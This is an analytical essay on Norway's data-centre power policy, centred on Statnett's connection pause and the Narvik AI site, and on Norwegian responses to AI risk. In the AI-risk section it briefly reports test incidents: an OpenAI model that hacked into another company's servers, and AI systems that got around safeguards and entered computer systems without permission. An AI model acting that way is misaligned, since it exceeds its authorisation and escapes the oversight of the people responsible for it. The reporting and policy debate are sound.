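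Statnett's stated reason is the secure operation of the power system. The problem is partly the large volume in the table above and partly the way AI centres use power. Production and consumption on a grid have to match from second to second, but thousands of chips working on the same job can start and stop together, so the grid gains or loses a large load almost at once. The government wants Statnett to set conditions that prevent such swings.

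The trade association Norsk datasenterindustri (NDI) accepts part of this. In comments on a proposed system for reporting planned consumption, NDI says that data centres' load is often steady but can change quickly, and that it differs greatly between AI centres and other kinds. NDI wants a trial period of at least a year and evidence that the benefits to the grid justify the costs to operators.

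A reservation doesn't guarantee an exemption from the pause. Sævold reports that only six of the 24 reservations due for connection before 1 August 2027 may go ahead as normal. The stop in technical approvals probably explains why some of the other 18 can't, since a project can have a reservation without an approval.

Narvik has 230 MW reserved, but it is unclear whether it is among the six. The 290 MW expansion is in a weaker position because it would need capacity beyond the 230 MW that Sævold says is reserved. Hemnes would too, unless Nscale already has a reservation there. A site of that size would probably also connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid.

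Statnett had already put further large reservations on hold in April 2026 in the area north of Svartisen, a glacier near the Arctic Circle. This area includes Narvik. In a letter to NVE on 15 June, Statnett (2026) wrote that it had learned more about the region's supply and did not want to replace existing customers who dropped out. It plans to reassess the situation every year. In May, NVE's regulatory arm had asked whether every customer with reserved capacity there would still get a connection, according to a second letter of the same date (Statnett, 2026). The question suggests that the regulator did not regard those reservations as safe.

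### From registration to licensing

Until the autumn of 2026 the government defended a much lighter system. Since January 2025 data centre operators have had to register with Nkom and report where they are, what services they provide and how much power they subscribe to. In a letter of 16 December 2025, published by Stortinget (2025), the government said these requirements put Norway ahead of other European countries in regulating the industry.

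The letter responded to a proposal from the Socialist Left Party (SV) for a national licensing system. The party wanted licences to depend on benefit to society, openness about owners and customers, and use of waste heat, according to Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)*. Tung, then digitalisation minister, still opposed licensing in July 2026. In Digi.no's *Flere partier krever konsesjonskrav for datasentre* (2026), she argued that energy policy was the right way to deal with a power shortage and warned that licensing might breach EEA rules.

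The opposition was broad by then. *Varsler innstramming i datasenter-politikken* (Skårderud, 2026) reports that the Conservatives, the Centre Party, SV and the far-left Red Party were demanding stricter rules from Tung's successor, Micaelsen. On the day of Statnett's pause, the government changed course and said that it aimed to introduce licensing (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge*, 2026). *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (Norway's News in English, 2026) adds a tactical motive, which is that the crackdown could help Labour get its budget through parliament.

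Viseth (2026), in *Dette lukter det søksmål av*, reports that the government wants to license existing data centres as well as new ones. It would also end the grid companies' duty to connect everyone who asks and set aside more capacity for homes, hospitals and small firms. Arbeiderpartiet, the governing party, adds in *Norge trenger datasentre* that large consumers should pay more of the grid costs they cause, and that the state might own part of especially useful projects.

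The dispute depends on which data centres count as useful. Micaelsen said that a centre that keeps health data and tax systems running is useful, but one that mines cryptocurrency isn't. Narvik is harder to classify because Microsoft could use it for hospital records, office software or a chatbot that writes poems, and the mix may change from week to week. The government plans to present its criteria in the autumn of 2027 and is considering following Denmark, which has defined a socially useful data centre in law.

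That timetable leaves a gap because the pause ends by August 2027, before the criteria arrive. SV's Lars Haltbrekken wants all new centres to wait until licensing is in place (Nejad, 2026, *Åpner for inngrep i eksisterende datasentre*). Without a measure like this, developers would have good reason to rush for reservations between the two dates.

Licensing existing centres could also end in court. Viseth recalls that the state lost in the Supreme Court in 2010 after retroactively changing how it taxed shipping companies. A licence for future operation should be easier to defend than a tax on past profits, particularly with the generous transitional arrangements the government has promised. But an owner who built legally and was then refused a licence would still have a serious complaint. Tung's EEA objection also remains. A test that favours services for Norwegians could be harder to reconcile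 with a common market than limits based on grid safety, which apply equally to everyone.

The industry would rather tackle the grid queue first. In Digi.no's *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner* (2026), NDI's director Reynir Johannesson points out that Poland cut its queue by 90 per cent within months by requiring applicants to put money down. This is a good idea for Norway too, because much of the demand may be speculative, and it could take effect long before a licensing law. It wouldn't settle who should get the power if the serious applicants still wanted more than the grid could deliver.

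### What Norway gets for the power

The best argument for Narvik is its location. Northern Norway has a lot of hydropower, few people and limited lines to carry the electricity south. Nscale cited these conditions in 2025, along with the low prices that result. A data centre doesn't need those lines because it uses the electricity locally and sends the results of its computing out by fibre cable. If the alternative is to sell the power cheaply or let water run past the turbines, using it in Kvandal is a clear gain.

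Statnett's hold north of Svartisen weakens this argument without refuting it. A region can have a surplus over the whole year and still run short on a cold evening when an important line fails. The most important figure is therefore the spare capacity in that hour once all customers with reserved capacity have connected. A comfortable margin would remove much of the force of the local objection to Narvik's first 230 MW, but if the margin is thin, cheap power in July does not answer that objection.

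When a data centre uses up a surplus of electricity, that surplus also no longer keeps prices down for nearby consumers. Viseth reports that NVE has warned that both electricity prices and grid charges will soar if the growth continues. How much of any rise the Narvik data centre would cause depends on the northern market, so a credible estimate for that price area would be more useful than a national average.

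Higher prices would probably not deter Microsoft's supplier. An extra 0.10 kroner per kilowatt-hour would cost a 230 MW site about NOK 200 million a year at full load, or around $20 million, while the first Microsoft contract alone is worth an average of $1.24 billion a year. Households and smelters are far less able to absorb the increase. Supporters of licensing can reasonably conclude that data centres would get the electricity if price alone decided. Abelia, an employers' association for technology companies, disagrees and warns of political and bureaucratic chaos if politicians decide which industries get electricity. It cites Norway's experience with subsidised batteries and hydrogen, which lends the warning some support.

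The effect on jobs is harder to assess because few numbers are public. According to Johannesson, companies invest billions of kroner in Norwegian data centres every month, and most of it goes to suppliers who employ builders, electricians and engineers. Much of that work ends when the building is finished. In 2025 Nscale promised a "long-term operational presence" in Narvik but gave no number of permanent jobs. The government's goal, set out in Regjeringen.no's *An industry that contributes to value creation and jobs*, is for data centres to create jobs and value locally. But the centres also compete for scarce labour and land, as well as electricity, according to Teknologirådet's *Data centres in Norway*.

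Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, has compared AI to aluminium and fertiliser, earlier industries that turned Norwegian power into exports. To test whether AI is a worthy successor to them or mainly a large consumer of electricity, one could compare the permanent jobs and local tax income per megawatt from the Narvik data centre with those from the industrial projects that would otherwise use the same capacity.

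OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2025 that Europe needs more computing power for its own researchers and companies. A site in Norway is subject to Norwegian law and close to European users, which would be useful if access to American data centres became uncertain. But Nscale and Aker also promoted the project as "sovereign" infrastructure, a poor description now that the only customer with a known binding contract is an American company. The 2025 plan included priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers. Even a tiny share of the capacity would help them, for example with Norwegian-language models, since 100,000 chips could in principle supply the 270,000 GPU-hours of the Mímir experiment in under three hours. How much they benefit will depend on how many hours Nscale sets aside for them and what it charges.

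The AI boom could also end before the investment has paid for itself. Microsoft's second order, seven months after the first, is good evidence of demand in 2027, but much weaker evidence of demand in 2031 or 2032, when a five-year contract that starts in 2026 or 2027 runs out. Nscale's shareholders, including Aker, would bear most of the loss on idle chips. Power lines, however, last for decades, and other customers pay whatever share of the grid's cost a departed data centre does not. Labour's proposal to charge large consumers more would reduce that exposure, especially if the state also demanded guarantees for the years after the contract. The exposure can be estimated by comparing the cost of the grid built for Narvik with the payments Nscale must make even if Microsoft leaves.

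## Norwegian positions on AI risk

Norway can decide whether a data centre in Narvik gets electricity, but it has little influence over the AI models that run there. American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, and in 2026 several leading figures in the American industry warned that AI could become too dangerous to control. Norwegian institutions and campaigners disagree about how to respond and how much a country of 5.6 million people can achieve.

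### The government's call for control

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at the American developer Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Over 1,000 AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow development, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had also issued warnings. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that if three heads of arms companies had admitted to losing control of their products, the authorities would have stepped in. Because the AI companies were American, Støre contacted other governments to discuss a political response.

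The result was a joint appeal with Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The two agreed on it at a dinner for European leaders in Rovaniemi and launched it about a week later, on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
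2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in all regions get scientific capacity and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

The first demand calls on companies to make testing mandatory, but a company can only bind itself. Binding its competitors too would require a law, and the text doesn't specify which government should pass it.

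At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries. The United States and China were not among them.

Norway signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI on 5 September 2024, the day the treaty opened for signature. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. States that join the treaty must ensure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also give people effective remedies and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The treaty's rules apply to public authorities, and each state chooses whether to apply them to private companies too or address the risks from companies in some other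 way.

The convention excludes defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use, and it lets states exempt activities that protect national security. It would therefore do little about a dangerous model that a developer has not released. Norway does not have to carry out the treaty until ratification, and it is unclear whether Norway has ratified it or whether it is in force.

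The Norwegian government had started work on a new strategy for AI and AI safety by 12 October 2026. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that officials had met specialists to get advice, partly to help follow up the appeal, and that researchers were warning of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats.

On 12 November Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed a statement of intent with Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out plans to explore closer cooperation between KI-Norge and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. The two bodies would share security-testing methods and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The statement is not legally binding.

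### Teknologirådet and the question of who is in control

Teknologirådet can advise but has no power to regulate. Its *Generative artificial intelligence in Norway* described AI as increasingly powerful and versatile but also harder to understand and control. In December 2025 it published a more speculative report with the human rights institution NIM (Teknologirådet and NIM, 2025). The report describes four imagined versions of 2030 in which superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence beyond the human level, already exists. The versions differ in who controls the superintelligence.

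| Who has control in 2030 | Main danger |
| --- | --- |
| Companies | People's rights depend on contract terms and the market |
| States | The state becomes too powerful for anyone to hold in check |
| Global institutions | Great powers dominate the negotiations, and protection varies by region |
| Nobody | No authority can protect people from misuse |

Global control comes out best. It protects against the most destructive effects, and a country like Norway could keep its courts, welfare state and civil rights in roughly their present form. Nordic countries would still have to accept that others had set the main rules without them.

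The two institutions don't predict that any of this will happen. They cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who together gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at most kinds of tasks by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They also cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly because organisations take time to adopt it. Some of the report's evidence is already out of date. It describes models that could do about an hour of human work on their own, but newer models passed that level long ago.

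One of the six conclusions is that states probably cannot regulate superintelligence on their own, which makes international cooperation more important. Støre's appeal nine months later fits that advice, but he explained it by the warnings from the AI industry, so the timing is weak evidence that the report influenced the government. The conclusions are too general to act on easily. They call for openness, dispersed power and effective enforcement of laws, but don't name a law to change or an agency to strengthen.

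### Steering AI or stopping it

Langsikt, a think tank that calls itself politically independent, has modelled its Ten AI Commandments on the ten "oil commandments" of 1971. Those were the principles by which Norwegian politicians set out to keep the new petroleum industry under national control. ANE's *Can we still shape the future of AI?* (2026), an interview with Langsikt's managing director, Eirik Mofoss, introduces the AI commandments. Langsikt says that data and AI, like oil, could create enormous value while changing power, work and society in ways that are hard to reverse.

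The comparison with oil is a good argument for setting principles before an industry becomes too powerful to accept them. But Norway could dictate terms to foreign oil companies because the oil lay under its own seabed. For AI, Norway has electricity, public data and a large market for digital services, but foreign companies own the leading models. The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding how Norway should use AI than for preventing an accident at an AI lab in California.

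*Standard for tillitvekkende kunstig intelligens* (2024), by the think tank Langsikt and EY, gives Norwegian companies and public bodies an overview of AI risks and ways to manage them. In a submission to the government's digitalisation strategy, Langsiktig, probably the same think tank, proposed turning Digdir into a national hub for AI expertise. It also noted that many experts fear very serious consequences for humanity if systems become highly capable before anyone can make them safe.

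The campaign group Tryggere KI ("Safer AI") puts that fear first. In August, prompted by an incident in which an OpenAI model under test had hacked into another company's servers, board members Johansson and Kristian Wold argued in *OpenAI-modell var på rømmen. Nå må Norge våkne på KI-sikkerhet* (Johansson, 2026) that Norway was behind in the international debate on AI safety and that the world's countries would eventually have to coordinate. In November, Wold (2026), in *Trygg KI*, cited a leading developer's statement that AI was now speeding up its own development enough to cross the company's safety threshold, and concluded that nobody can assume the development will slow down by itself.

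PauseAI Norway belongs to an international movement with a more drastic demand, that governments agree to halt the training of the most powerful models until someone can show how to build them safely. The main argument for a halt is that it would give rule-makers time to catch up. Treaties and testing regimes take years, and if AI is already accelerating AI research, the rules may arrive after the systems they were meant to govern.

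Langsikt's proposals require much less international agreement than a pause. Norway can train civil servants and build up Digdir whatever Washington and Beijing decide, but a pause in Norway alone would stop almost no AI development. Stubb rejected the campaigners' priority more directly when he launched the appeal with Støre. He told NTB that the world could compete, cooperate or slow the development down, and that cooperation was the best way forward.

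### Is there reason to act now?

Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal judgement, and nobody can reliably measure such a probability. The people making these warnings may also benefit from them, since talk of an all-powerful technology can attract investors and strict rules can keep smaller competitors out. But criticising their own product seems a poor reason to trust the companies' staff less, and many of those who signed the appeal to slow down have jobs that depend on the technology advancing.

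Some action is justified whether or not the 10 per cent figure is right. Støre, Stubb and the other signatories justified their appeal partly by noting that AI systems had already got around safeguards during testing, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real computer systems without permission. Reporting such incidents and testing models before release would be worthwhile even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that progress will be slow. These measures are a small burden compared with a global pause, which would also delay medicines and other benefits. To accept a pause, one has to believe that the danger is either close or so large that even a small probability justifies the disruption.

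Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder and a member of Teknologirådet, supports regulating the large technology companies but sees the appeal as another sign that Europe regulates instead of innovating (interview in Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). His criticism is stronger against rules for ordinary AI products, which Norwegian start-ups make. Compulsory tests for frontier models would hardly affect those start-ups, as long as the rules apply only to the most powerful systems.

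Norway's more immediate choice is whether to build its own expertise. In *Jeg er bekymret. Jeg tror ikke vi tar farene ved KI nok på alvor*, Braathen (2026), a master's student in economics, wants a full AI safety institute and thinks the country is sleepwalking towards a possible catastrophe. Norway has some capacity to build on, since Simula decided to open a Centre for AI Security and Safety in 2026, with one part studying deliberate attacks and the other unintended harm.

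A Norwegian institute could not simply copy the British one, because testing a frontier model before release requires access that only its developer can give, and developers have little reason to repeat the tests with every small country. Norway might get more from sending specialists to work with AISI and using its results, while testing at home how models behave in Norwegian hospitals, power grids and public services. The government would still need enough people of its own to understand those results and notice if a British test left out something important to Norway. It is unclear how many Norwegians would want to pay for this.

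### What a small country can change

Goodwin told Eriksen that a signature from Støre does not control what an American company researches or develops. In the same article, Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, said that the appeal contains no treaty, obligations or sanctions, and described it as a promise to want to make rules. Both are right about the text, though Goodwin did not rule out that such appeals could matter in the long run, and by October was positive about Norway taking the initiative.

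In Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026), Prime Minister Støre conceded that progress on international AI control depends heavily on China and the United States. He placed some hope in the G7, a group of large economies that was working on the issue under French leadership. The group includes the United States but not Norway. Støre also said that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had welcomed the appeal.

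Støre was thinking of nuclear technology, which can produce electricity or bombs and which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects. The agency's history supports his critics' case as much as his own. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed its creation in 1957 because each had reasons to stop others from getting the bomb. Inspectors could also look for uranium and reactors, whereas a trained AI model is a file that someone can copy. However, the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a leading model are much harder to hide.

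Norway has more encouraging experience with weapons treaties. In Oslo, countries adopted a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and signed a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Those treaties could still protect people in the countries that joined, because an army that gives up its mines stops laying them. An AI treaty without the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, would do much less, since a model that escaped control in California or Shenzhen could still harm people in the countries that had signed.

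Norway therefore has a useful but limited role. It can keep the subject on the agenda, gather support from countries that the great powers might ignore individually, and offer practical help with incident reporting. It could also require operators of large data centres on its territory to disclose who trains frontier models there, which would give an international inspectorate information it could use. The appeal does not commit Norway to this, so Støre is asking other countries to accept oversight that Norway has not yet offered to try at home.

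### What a shareholder can change

Norway also owns part of the AI industry through the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, which held shares in about 9,200 companies in 2023. The fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), published its view on AI on 15 August of that year. The paper, *Responsible artificial intelligence* by Tangen and Ihenacho, sets out demands in three areas.

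Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) holds boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI, and expects them to have enough expertise to match the risks. Companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, tell people when they are dealing with AI, and give auditors or regulators the information they need to check those systems. They should also assess what happens if a system fails, put extra controls on systems that pose particularly severe risks, and let independent parties verify and regularly audit their work. NBIM's *Consumer interests* (2024), which sets out its expectations on consumer protection, also emphasises human oversight and control.

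The fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, and its governance chief, Carine Smith Ihenacho, also support comprehensive regulation. They noted that many experts and companies favoured an international oversight body, three years before Støre and Stubb proposed exploring one. The executives' reasoning is financial, because a fund that owns a little of almost everything gains less from one company's reckless success than it loses if that company damages the rest of the economy.

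The fund has an equally strong interest in AI spreading quickly. In Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023), Tangen said that companies which failed to engage with AI would show themselves to be "complete morons". The fund can promote the use of AI to draft reports and demand controls on the development of dangerous frontier models without contradiction. Its interests could conflict, however, at companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, whose share prices benefit from rapid development. If safety required these companies to slow down, the fund would have to press them to do so even though it could lose money, at least for some years.

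NBIM's best-known method so far is talking to company boards. It shared its view on AI with the boards of 60 of its largest holdings, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). These were less than 1 per cent of the companies it held shares in, but the choice was sensible because large companies do most of the expensive development. A year after the paper, Ihenacho said that boards still had a lot to learn. They should know, for example, what their AI policy is, how much risk they accept and where customers interact with AI.

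Better-informed directors may ask harder questions, but NBIM cannot force them to act on the answers. It typically owns only one or two per cent of a company. At Alphabet and Meta the founders control a majority of the votes, so they can defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports. The fund has no vote in privately held developers and can influence them only through their listed owners and business partners.

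NBIM publishes how it will vote five days before a shareholder meeting, which makes it easier for other large investors to vote the same way and so increases its influence. Its votes on AI proposals are a better test of its position than the 2023 paper, especially when management recommends voting against them. A vote for independent audits at a company that resists them would publicly record the fund's demands and its disagreement with the board, even if the proposal failed.
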